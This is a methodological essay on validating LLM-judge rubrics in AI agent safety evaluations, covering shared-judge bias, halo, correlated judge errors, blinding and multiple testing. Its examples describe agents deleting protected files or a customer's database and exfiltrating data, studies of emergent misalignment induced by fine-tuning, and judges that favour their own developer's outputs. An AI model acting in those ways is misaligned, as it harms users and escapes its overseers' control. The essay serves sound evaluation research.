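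Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Agreement between two measures of the same thing is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. When the same model reads the same transcript twice, once to score the rubric and once to score the outcome, the correlation lies much nearer the reliability end than the term "validity coefficient" implies.

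Organisational psychologists, who often take both the predictor and the outcome from one questionnaire, call this problem common method variance. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) reviews its possible sources and the design and statistical methods for controlling it. Others think the worry is overstated, or at least badly framed. *A New Perspective on Method Variance* (Spector, Rosen and colleagues, 2019) questions the idea that a method inherently produces variance, and favours examining each measure separately. This approach makes sense for rubrics too, because a judge's taste in tone could easily affect an item about respectful wording but is unlikely to affect an item on whether the agent ran the test suite.

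### What a leaning adds to a correlation

Suppose the judge has a leaning, such as a dislike of curt transcripts, that is unrelated to how safely the agent really behaved. Let a be the correlation between the leaning and the item score, and b the correlation between the leaning and the outcome score. Psychometricians call a and b loadings. Then

observed correlation = true part + a × b

The square of a loading is the share of a score's variance that the judge's leaning explains. If the leaning explains 30 per cent of the variance in each score, both loadings are √0.30, or about 0.55, and their product is 0.30. The scores would then correlate at 0.30 even if the two behaviours were unrelated. If the leaning pushes the two scores in opposite directions, the product is negative and the observed correlation is too low.

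The true part is usually smaller than the real correlation between the behaviours, because only some of the variance in each score reflects behaviour. Suppose the behaviour accounts for 50 per cent of the variance in each score, the leaning for 30 per cent and random error for the remaining 20. If the real correlation is 0.40, the true part is 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.20, and the leaning adds 0.30, so the team observes 0.50. If the real correlation is 0.80, the team observes 0.70, which is too low. With these shares, a shared judge exaggerates the relation between the two behaviours only when the real correlation is below 0.60. But the observed correlation is always a poor guide, because a team that sees 0.50 can't tell how much of it comes from the leaning.

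Collecting more transcripts doesn't solve this and can make it worse. Suppose the item and the outcome are unrelated across many prompts. In each score, 0.2 of the variance comes from real differences between prompts, 0.2 from the judge's leaning for or against each prompt's typical style, and 0.6 from random error in single transcripts. With one transcript per prompt, the expected correlation is 0.2/1.0, or 0.20. Averaging over 200 transcripts per prompt cuts the random error to 0.003, so the judge's leaning makes up a larger share of the remaining variance and the expected correlation rises to 0.2/0.403, or 0.50.

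A judge's bias distorts the correlation between rubric and outcome scores only if it varies with the condition. A judge that is equally harsh everywhere shifts every score by the same amount, which doesn't change the correlation. Bias that varies randomly among transcripts under the same prompt averages out along with the other errors. But designed conditions nearly always differ in style as well as behaviour, which can make the bias vary with the condition.

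Running the same judge several times doesn't reveal its bias either. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10. The noise between repeat runs of one judge was 0.095, while the noise between different judges was 1.439. Some of the noise between judges is presumably there because some judges are uniformly harsher than others, which doesn't affect a correlation.

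*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separates differences in judges' severity from other sources of variance in their scores. In this preregistered audit, 12 language models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, yet each model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity accounted for 16.7 per cent of the total variance, disagreement between judges about particular essays for 14.3 per cent, and differences between repeat runs for 7.8 per cent. Averaging repeat runs reduces only the last of these three sources.

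The disagreement about particular essays accounts for about 17 per cent of the variance in a single judge's scores. If it affected the judge's outcome scores to the same degree, it would add roughly 0.17 to the correlation between rubric and outcome scores. This is a rough figure from a different task, and it excludes any bias that all 12 models share.

### Measuring halo in language models

Sunkavalli also looked for halo directly. Each essay received five sub-scores, and the audit used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each sub-score. If a judge scored the five qualities separately, the residuals should be nearly uncorrelated. Their average correlation was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

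The preregistered analysis compared the models' halo with that of trained human raters, who had scored a different set of English essays and averaged 0.15. The models appeared to have more halo than the humans, by slightly more than the margin the audit had set in advance. A reviewer then objected that the two groups had used different rubrics on different essays. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays as the humans, using the humans' rubrics, the models showed less halo. On one set, the typical model had a halo of 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the typical model had 0.37, and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59.

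The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses. Their halo looked smaller in the first because the statistical model was fitted to human scores alone, and refitting it with the language models included changed what counted as essay quality. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved and concedes that nobody might have asked for the extra check if the first result had gone the other way. Because a halo figure depends on which raters the statistical model is fitted to, a figure from one study is almost useless as a benchmark for another. Comparisons within one study are safer. For example, when six of the cheaper models scored each quality in a separate call, without access to their other sub-scores, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

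Many teams would instead check a rubric's internal consistency, which measures how strongly its items agree with one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why this can't establish that the judge is accurate. Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every line of a ten-line checklist was known, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong on 4.7 per cent of lines, yet KR-20, the standard internal-consistency coefficient for yes-or-no items, was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523).

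A perfect judge would also have produced a KR-20 of 0.52, so that value doesn't show that the judge was mediocre. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7 per cent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

The near-match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, they would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but they clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised it again. Errors that cluster within an answer have the same effect as halo, so a judge with more halo can make a rubric look more consistent.

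Zhu explains that when one judge works under one prompt, the data vary between answers and between checklist lines but not between judges, so no formula can extract the judge's share. To measure it, a team needs either correct labels or some variation in the judge or its instructions. With labels, Zhu could report the judge's error rates, which are far more useful than the figure of 0.52. The judge accepted 10.4 per cent of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 per cent of those that were present.

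### When judges agree with models and people don't

Language models can also share leanings across developers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the best available illustration. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unasked-for disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each. The answers grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models. Three judge models rated all of them on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. No judge rated a model from its own developer.

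On most traits, what the models reported about themselves had little to do with how anyone rated them. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09. The exception that matters here is responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user:

| Comparison across 25 models | Correlation for responsiveness |
|---|---|
| Self-report and judge models | 0.53 |
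| Self-report and human raters | 0.18 |
| Judge models and human raters | 0.59 |

The questionnaire barely tracks the human ratings, but a team with only the first row would conclude that it worked. Adding the third row would make the team even more confident, since the judges agree with people and the questionnaire agrees with the judges. But those two correlations don't imply that the questionnaire agrees with people unless they are very high, because the part of the judges' ratings that matches the questionnaire may not be the part that matches people.

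Contreras suggests that training may lead models to describe themselves as a "helpful assistant". If so, judge models may favour responses that match that description. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the correlation between self-report and judge scores, which was 0.67 after Contreras controlled for them.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, but responsiveness is one of five traits, and correcting for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.21. Contreras also tested whether a single quality underlying all three measures could have produced the pattern. If so, self-report and human ratings should correlate at least as highly as the product of the other two correlations, about 0.32. The observed 0.18 is lower, but the interval around the shortfall includes zero, so a single common factor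 remains possible. The human ratings were noisy, with a reliability of 0.47 on this trait, but correcting for this raises 0.18 only to 0.26, so noise probably explains a small part of the gap.

Contreras also used counts, which need no rater. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with the number of words in a response, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, so the judges seem to have relied heavily on length. But counts can also fail to measure what they are meant to. A tally of refusal phrases should have correlated positively with human ratings of how guarded a model was, but the correlation was −0.42, and Contreras discarded the tally.

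### Why a second judge is only partly independent

Having a different model score the outcome helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and capable models often make the same ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) had judge models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different developers, but their errors correlated at 0.56 on a general test set and 0.60 on a set of safety comparisons. The design effect can be calculated for judges as it is for transcripts, using the average error correlation instead of the ICC. By that calculation, the three judges together provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, and any two of them provide about as much as 1.3.

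Changing the developer made little difference to how strongly the models' errors were correlated. On the general set, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It fell to 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight one. For such pairs on the safety set, the averages that Hossain and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.16.

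The small models could still be useful for estimating condition averages, even though they were right only about two-thirds of the time when choosing between two responses. If a weak judge's errors are mostly random, 200 transcripts per prompt will average them out, but they won't remove a strong judge's bias. The team would have to check whether the errors are mostly random, since a weak judge can also be biased.

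Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, using sentence pairs that 100 people had already labelled. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at their average error correlation of 0.39, adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, less than one such case would be expected. The difficulty of the items explained little of this.

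Even using a different kind of model as the second judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On the 84 verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. On all seven sets with graded items, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

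Some of those "errors" may reflect faulty labels. Where several people had rated the response, most of Jev's confident errors fell on cases in which the raters disagreed. The human raters had also worked from instructions that the judges did not see, so the judges may have shared a reasonable reading of the rubric rather than a bias. This distinction matters less for a validation study, because two judges' agreement isn't evidence about harm if their shared reading differs from what the team means by harm. Scoring each item in a separate call didn't help either, since the language models repeated 96.8 per cent of the same errors when they read whole rubrics at once.

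Switching to a judge from another developer protects against one known bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared nine models' ratings with those of trained people and found that some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overrated their own responses and those of related models. In a study that compares agents from several developers, such a judge would raise both the item scores and the outcome scores of agents built on related models.

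The choice of judge can matter less when items have definite answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when judges marked exam answers against a rubric built on the official solutions, the choice of judge contributed only 0.2 per cent of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, the judges disagreed more. When Huang and colleagues rewrote their rubric around things a judge can count, the spread between strong judges fell by 85 per cent. A safety item rarely has an official solution, but "lists the files it will delete before deleting them" leaves less room for a judge's bias than "acts with due care".

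### Separating three faults

A high correlation from one judge can have three different causes, and the remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

| Fault | Effect on the correlation | Would a second judge fix it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same judge scores the item and the outcome | Usually raises it, but lowers it if the leaning pushes the scores in opposite directions | Partly | Read the outcome from the state of the environment |
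| The judge can infer the condition | Pushes it towards what the judge expects, usually a strong positive correlation | No, if the second judge sees the same clues | Hide the condition |
| The item restates the outcome | Raises it | No, even if people do the scoring | Change the item, or score it on an earlier part of the transcript |

For a coding agent, the team can measure the outcome without relying on a judge by checking the computer after the run. A script can test whether the protected folder still exists, whether data left the machine, and whether the agent changed a file it had no permission to touch. Someone still has to decide which changes count as harmful, and the failure of Contreras's refusal tally is a good reason to read a few dozen transcripts and confirm that the script catches what it should. Where no such check exists, as with harmful advice, the team can use two judges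 from different developers, neither of them the agent's developer. It should also score the rubric items and the outcome in separate calls. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes the scoring software that Rao and Callison-Burch used, recommends a separate call for each item to stop judges conflating them.

Taking the outcome from the environment doesn't protect against a judge that can see the condition. Suppose the judge sees the instruction to misbehave and gives every transcript under it a low item score without reading further. Because that instruction does produce more harm, the condition averages will correlate strongly with a perfectly objective outcome, even though the judge scored only the instruction.

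Blinding therefore has to cover the item scores as well as the outcome. The first step is to remove the system prompt, as Gupta and colleagues did for Bloom. The agent may still quote its instructions, so the team should remove those passages too. A judge can't score some items blind, because it needs to know an agent's permissions to decide whether the agent exceeded them. For those items, the team can give the judge only the permissions, in the same format for every condition.

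To test how much seeing the system prompt would affect the judge, give it the same 100 transcripts twice, once with the strict prompt attached and once with the reckless one. Any systematic change in the scores must come from the prompt, and its size shows how much imperfect blinding could bias them. Clues in the agent's style need a different test, such as having another model rewrite the transcripts in a uniform tone. Asking the judge to guess the condition is a weak test of blinding, because the judge can guess correctly from the agent's behaviour, which it is supposed to consider. Contreras lists both blinded judgments and rewritten responses as checks that remain to be done on the responsiveness result.

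Overlap between item and outcome is the easiest of these faults to miss, because it can occur even when every score is correct. The best item in the imagined study was "asks before doing something it cannot undo". If an agent deletes a customer's database without asking, that one act lowers the item score and also counts as the harmful action. The correlation then partly reflects the team counting one event twice. The strongest link in Wang and colleagues' audit of safety benchmarks may have the same problem, because it was between two tests of compliance with harmful requests.

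To claim prediction, the team should score the item on an early part of the transcript and count only later harm. The cut has to come at the same point in every transcript, such as after the tenth command. If the team cuts harmful transcripts just before the harm and leaves safe ones whole, the transcript's length reveals the outcome. The team should also drop transcripts in which the harm came before the cut and report how many there were. Alternatively, it can keep the item as it is and describe the result as agreement between two measures of the same conduct, which may be useful but is evidence of reliability rather than prediction.

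A small set of human labels can directly measure the judge's tendency to err in the same direction on the rubric item and the outcome. Suppose one person scores the item and a different person labels the outcome as harmful or not in the same 100 transcripts, 20 from each prompt. For each transcript, the team subtracts the human item score from the judge's and does the same for the outcome, then correlates the two differences across transcripts. If the judge tends to be too harsh on both measurements of the same transcripts, the differences will correlate positively. If one person did both jobs, that person's own halo effect would appear in both differences and bias the correlation. With 100 transcripts, the estimate is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the team could detect a strong tendency but not correct for it precisely.

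### Reading a two-by-two table of judges

A team without human labels can still apply Campbell and Fiske's logic by having two judges each score both the item and the outcome. Suppose the correlations come out like this:

| | Outcome scored by judge A | Outcome scored by judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Item scored by judge A | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Item scored by judge B | 0.45 | 0.80 |

When the same judge scores both the rubric and the outcome, the correlation is 0.35 higher. Random error can't explain this gap if each judge is about equally reliable on the two tasks wherever it appears, because error would lower the same-judge correlations too. The table is therefore good evidence that something specific to each judge affects both of its scores. In the simple model with equal loadings, a judge-specific factor that explains 35 per cent of the variance in each score would produce the gap. Judge A, for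 example, may use a broader definition of "cannot undo" in both tasks, which need not reflect prejudice.

The table doesn't establish that 0.45 is the true part. Any leaning that the judges have in common raises all four cells. Let the two judges' leanings correlate by an amount c, and let L be what one judge's leaning adds to its own correlation. Then the same-judge correlation is the true part plus L, the cross-judge correlation is the true part plus cL, and the gap of 0.35 equals L(1 − c). Different values of c split the same table very differently:

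| Correlation between the judges' leanings | Added by a judge's leaning (L) | True part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The last row uses the error correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, although an error correlation isn't the same quantity as a correlation between leanings. The row describes an extreme case, in which the leaning accounts for 80 per cent of each score, but it fits the table exactly. If both judges could see a clue to the condition, the effect would be the same as that of a shared leaning. An item that restates the outcome would instead raise the true part.

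The 0.45 can also be too low. Random error in either score lowers it, so the real relation could be much stronger if the judges are noisy. The team should look at the two correlations missing from the table, the judges' agreement on the item and their agreement on the outcome. Campbell and Fiske require both to be higher than 0.45. If the judges agree on the item at only 0.45, judge A's item score predicts judge B's item score no better than it predicts judge B's verdict on harm, and there is little reason to think the item measures anything distinct from harm. Psychologists have more elaborate statistical models for such tables, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these often fail to converge and can leave it unclear what is trait and what is method. With two judges and two measurements, it is probably better to read the six correlations directly.

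Five prompts are too few to show that the condition-average correlations of 0.80 and 0.45 differ, since their 95 per cent intervals run from −0.28 to 0.99 and from −0.72 to 0.95. Contreras had 25 models and a gap of the same size, 0.53 against 0.18, which was barely significant before any correction.

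## Testing many rubric items at once

Contreras compared five traits. The team in the imagined study of a coding agent tested 20 rubric items across five system prompts and reported the best item, which correlated 0.90 with the outcome. Suppose none of the 20 items is related to harm or to any other item. Each still has a 5 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.05. The chance that none of the 20 p-values falls below 0.05 is 0.95^20, or 0.36, so the team has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" item. NBIS's *Multiple testing*, a set of Swedish course notes, gives the general formula for this chance as 1 − (1 − α)^m, for m independent tests at significance level α.

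### The best of 20 useless items

How high will the best correlation be? If a useless item's condition averages are independent draws from a normal distribution, the chance that its correlation across five conditions lies between −c and c is

(2/π) × [arcsin c + c√(1 − c²)]

For c = 0.90 this is 0.963. The chance that all 20 items stay inside that range is about 0.47, so the best item reaches a correlation of 0.90 or more, positive or negative, in 53 per cent of such studies. Setting the twentieth power of the formula to one half gives the median, c = 0.91. The team's 0.90 is therefore slightly below the median for the best of 20 useless items. If a team ignores negative correlations, that median is still 0.85.

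The outcomes don't have to be normally distributed for this to work, but the item averages do, and five points are too few to check whether they are. Suppose a useless item's average is far lower on one random prompt than on the other four. There is a one in five chance that this prompt is the instruction to misbehave, which is also the outlier in the outcomes. In that case, the correlation between the item averages and the outcomes will be about 0.97.

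Using ranks avoids that assumption. A useless item has 2 chances in 120 of putting five conditions in perfect order, forwards or backwards, so the chance that at least one of 20 independent useless items does so is 1 − (59/60)^20, or 29 per cent. With four conditions, the chance is 1 in 12 for a single item and 1 − (11/12)^20, or 82 per cent, for at least one of 20. The team's Spearman correlation of 0.90 across five conditions has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, which is also 1 in 12, so at least one of 20 such items would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, 82 per cent of the time.

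### Corrections for many tests

The family-wise error rate is the chance that a study produces one or more false positives. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among all the positive results. *Multiple test corrections*, a University of Dundee lecture, gives an example of 1,000 tests, of which 30 had a real effect. Without correction, 86 tests were significant, and 56 of those (65 per cent) were false positives. A correction that controls the family-wise error rate left four significant tests, all real, but missed the other 26 real effects.

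The lecture also lists five p-values that show how the common corrections differ. The table gives the highest p-value that each method accepts at each position:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

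The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for every p-value. Two results remain significant here. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here it keeps three results. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never keeps fewer results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

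Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the five p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each by multiplying its rank by 0.05/5. It then finds the largest p-value that does not exceed its limit, and keeps that item and all those ranked before it. Here it keeps four items. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. If every item is useless, any discovery is false, so the method then produces a false positive in at most 5 per cent of studies, as the stricter methods do.

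With 20 items, all three methods start with a significance threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The lowest p-value in the imagined study is 0.037, so that item is not significant under Bonferroni or Holm. It could be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg only if at least 14 other items had p-values nearly as low.

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's permutation method uses the data to work out how high the best of many correlations would go by chance. For the imagined study, the steps are:

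1. Compute all 20 correlations and note their sizes, ignoring sign.
2. Reassign the five outcomes to the five conditions in a different order, leaving each condition's 20 item averages together.
3. Compute the 20 correlations again and record only the largest.
4. Repeat for all 120 orderings.
5. For each item, count the share of orderings in which the largest correlation was at least as big as the item's own. This is its adjusted p-value, in the form that *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* calls single-step maxT.

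Recording the maximum controls the family-wise error rate because at least one item exceeds a threshold exactly when the largest does. Step 2 keeps the item averages together so that shuffling preserves any correlations between items. *Integration Analysis of Three Omics Data Using Penalized Regression Methods* describes a step-down version, which compares the best item with the maximum of all 20, the second best with the maximum of the remaining 19, and so on. It relates to the single-step version roughly as Holm does to Bonferroni.

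### Why corrections fail with few conditions

With few conditions, Bonferroni can easily require a p-value below the smallest that an exact rank test can give:

| Conditions | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most items Bonferroni can handle | Spearman correlation needed with 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 3 | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.0028 | 18 | Impossible |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 126 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 1,008 | 0.93 |

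With seven conditions, an item can reach significance but is unlikely to, because swapping just two neighbouring conditions gives a p-value of 0.0028, which is too high to pass. A very good but imperfect item could pass only with at least eight conditions.

The permutation method doesn't solve the five-condition study's problem either. Suppose the team uses Spearman correlations and one item orders the conditions perfectly. If the 20 items all rank the conditions differently, and no ranking is the reverse of another, then 40 of the 120 orderings will give some item a perfect positive or negative correlation, so the perfect item's adjusted p-value is 0.33. It can fall to 0.05 only if the 20 items share three rankings or fewer.

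A team could use the ordinary test of a Pearson correlation, which has no such floor. With five conditions and 20 items, it requires a correlation of at least 0.98. That threshold assumes a normal distribution far into the tail, which the team can't check with five points, so a pass would rest mostly on that assumption.

### When items measure much the same thing

Real rubric items are rarely independent. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 management consulting tasks to three AI research agents, and former consultants scored each of the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on five items. The correlations between items averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.45 (data integrity and format) to 0.74 (data integrity and execution precision). The same person scored all five items for a given response, so a halo effect, in which a scorer's overall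 impression influences each item score, may account for part of the correlation.

Twenty correlated items give chance fewer than 20 separate opportunities. Geneticists have the same problem, because neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, and they estimate an effective number of tests from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. (An eigenvalue measures how much of the items' total variation lies along one shared direction.) *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes several formulas. For k items, one of them simplifies to

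1 + (k − 1) × (1 − average squared correlation)

The average squared correlation between the five items in the consulting rubric is 0.364, so they count as about 3.5 independent tests. Another formula gives 3.0. It sums the fractional parts of the eigenvalues and adds 1 for each eigenvalue that is at least 1.

If 20 items were correlated to the same degree, they would count as about 13 tests by one formula and 9 by the other. The chance of at least one false positive would fall from 64 per cent to between 37 and 49 per cent. Bonferroni's limit would rise from 0.0025 to between 0.004 and 0.006. A perfect ordering of six conditions could meet the new limit, but a perfect ordering of five could not.

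A team's own five condition averages are too few for calculating the effective number of tests. A correlation matrix from five points has at most four eigenvalues above zero, so the fractional-part formula would count even 20 independent items as fewer than eight tests. Asthana and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating correlations from individual responses, but these may differ from the correlations between condition averages. The permutation method is safer because it doesn't require estimating the effective number.

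Rubric items are probably more strongly correlated across designed conditions than across ordinary responses. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets meant to induce misbehaviour, and measured how much eight kinds of misbehaviour changed. After they removed the average differences between datasets, one shared component explained 77.5 per cent of the variation. They report 1.63 effective dimensions for the eight behaviours, compared with about 7.4 when they shuffled the data. A team that divided 0.05 by 1.63 would correct far too little for multiple testing, because that statistic isn't an effective number of tests. Putting the same eigenvalues into the genetics formula gives about 4.1.

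Correcting for multiple tests also doesn't fix the problem of an outcome that is partly calculated from the items being tested. Asthana and colleagues correlated each of five items with whether a response was judged acceptable. All five correlations, from 0.34 to 0.55, were still highly significant after a Bonferroni correction. But a response counted as acceptable only if its five item scores averaged at least 2.5, none of them was zero, and it passed 80 per cent of a separate set of factual checks. Even five unrelated items would each correlate 0.45 with their own average. The factual checks alone are a better outcome, and the average item score correlated 0.80 with them.

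### Too many explanations for five outcomes

With five conditions, a regression can include only a few items before it stops being informative about which item matters. A regression on four items fits five numbers, one weight per item and a constant, to only five outcomes. If the four items' averages and the constant are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some choice of those numbers fits exactly, whatever the outcomes are.

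This is true whatever the items measure, so the average number of commas in a transcript would work as well as a score for caution. Across five conditions, one useless item explains a quarter of the variance on average, two explain half and three explain three-quarters. Twenty items contain 4,845 sets of four, and nearly all of these sets will explain the outcomes perfectly but predict different outcomes for the sixth prompt. Methods that pick a small set automatically, such as the lasso, will still return one, but the data give no reason to prefer it to the others.

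More transcripts under the same prompts won't help, because the five averages become more precise but the 4,845 sets still fit them just as well. Transcripts under a single prompt can distinguish the items, but only by how well each item identifies the dangerous transcripts under that prompt.

### Factorial designs

The items are hard to separate because an instruction to misbehave lowers many of their scores together. In a factorial design, the researcher crosses the features of the prompts, so that each one changes while the others stay the same. With two features, four prompts are enough. The scores and outcomes below are invented:

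| Told to word things cautiously | Told to confirm irreversible commands | Wording score | Confirmation score | Share without a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Yes | No | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| No | Yes | 2 | 4 | 92% |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 92% |

A team that ran only the top and bottom rows would find both items perfectly correlated with safety. Across all four rows, the correlation with safety is 0 for wording and 1.00 for confirmation.

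The design also needs fewer transcripts than testing each instruction separately. With 200 transcripts per prompt, the team can compare 400 that had the instruction to confirm with 400 that did not. The difference of 12 points has a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 17. Testing each instruction separately against a plain prompt with the same precision would take three groups of 400, or 1,200 transcripts instead of 800. The team still wouldn't know whether the two instructions together do more than each alone.

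Testing every combination of features doubles the number of prompts with each feature added. Five features need 32 prompts, and 20 would need more than a million. A design that Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published in 1946 can estimate 20 separate effects from 24 prompts, but only if no feature changes the effect of another, which is unlikely for instructions to a language model. It is more realistic to test all combinations of only the three or four items that matter most.

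The team should also check that each instruction changes the score on its own item and leaves the others roughly unchanged. Telling an agent to confirm commands, for example, may also make its wording more cautious, and the effects of the two features would again be hard to separate. Generalizing from these four wordings to other instructions of this kind would take perhaps five versions of each prompt, or 20 in all.

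### Choosing and testing on the same data

In *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney* (1950), Edward Cureton mocked the practice of selecting test items and validating them on the same people. He threw 85 numbered tags once for each of 29 students, picked the tags whose landings happened to match the students' grades, and scored the students on those tags alone. The resulting "test" correlated 0.82 with their grades.

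Brain researchers made a similar mistake decades later. In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles that reported correlations between brain activity and emotion or personality. More than half had first picked the spots in the brain where the correlation exceeded a threshold, then reported the average correlation in those spots. Some of the spots may well have been related to the emotion or trait being studied, but selecting them this way inflated the reported averages.

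The same exaggeration affects useful rubric items. Suppose each of 20 independent items has a true correlation of 0.30 with safety across prompts. By Fisher's approximation, the highest observed correlation will typically be about 0.93 in a study with five prompts and about 0.58 in one with 30. Reporting only significant items also exaggerates correlations. With five prompts, a correlation must be at least 0.88 to be significant, so every reported correlation will be at least that high, whatever its true value. A Bonferroni correction makes false positives rarer but worsens this exaggeration, because it raises the threshold to 0.98.

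### Choices that readers never see

After seeing results, a team can choose the definition of harm, the score threshold and the judge prompt as well as the rubric items. For example, three definitions, four thresholds and two prompts make 24 versions of the analysis, so with 20 items the team has 480 correlations to pick from. Many of these will be nearly the same, so the risk of a false positive is lower than it would be with 480 independent tests. But if the team reports only one correlation, readers can't correct for the others.

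Some of these choices can change a result substantially. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored one fine-tuned model's answers with the same judge. When they counted answers scoring below 30 out of 100 as misaligned, the rate was 26.87 per cent. Including answers that scored exactly 30 raised it to 42.00 per cent. Averaging over the judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, gave 32.71 per cent under both rules. On another model's answers, changing the judge raised the rate from 3.72 to 8.02 per cent. The wording of a prompt can matter even more. Lin cites experiments in which trivial formatting changes shifted language models' accuracy by up to 76 points.

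Comparisons between models are much less sensitive to the threshold than the rates are. Domingues and colleagues recomputed their ranking of eight models under 15 combinations of thresholds, and the ranking never changed by more than one swap of adjacent models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar check on 75 training runs. The training reduced misalignment in 98.7 per cent of runs at the most lenient threshold and 96.0 per cent at the strictest.

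That is reassuring for a large study, but with five conditions, swapping two in the ranking can decide whether an item reaches significance. If an item orders the five conditions perfectly and a new threshold swaps two neighbours, its Spearman correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.90 and its p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.083. A team that tries several thresholds has a fair chance of finding one that gives a p-value below 0.05.

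The choice of outcome probably matters more than the threshold. Domingues and colleagues compared their average across eight behaviours with the misalignment rate on eight widely used questions. The two measures correlated at 0.84 across 104 fine-tuned models but ranked 21 per cent of training dataset pairs in opposite order.

### Replacing eight questions with 240

Those eight questions are themselves a case of selection. The discoverers of emergent misalignment picked them after seeing that the answers were interesting, which probably helps explain why the rate was so much lower on their preregistered set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, built a replacement of 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and, separately, on secure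 code, then compared the two versions' alignment scores:

| Test | Gap between the two versions, in points |
|---|---|
| 8 questions chosen afterwards | 11.7 |
| 48 preregistered questions | 6.5 |
| 240 unfinished sentences | 13.4 |

The most important result is that the effect also appeared on the 240 new prompts. The gap was even larger than on the original eight, but the standardised effect, which divides the gap by the spread of the scores, fell from 0.78 to 0.60. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is probably because nobody had picked the new prompts for their results. But the new test also differs in format and subject matter, and more varied prompts can widen the spread, so selection may not be the reason. The fall from 11.7 to 6.5 is better evidence of selection, since both figures come from free-form questions.

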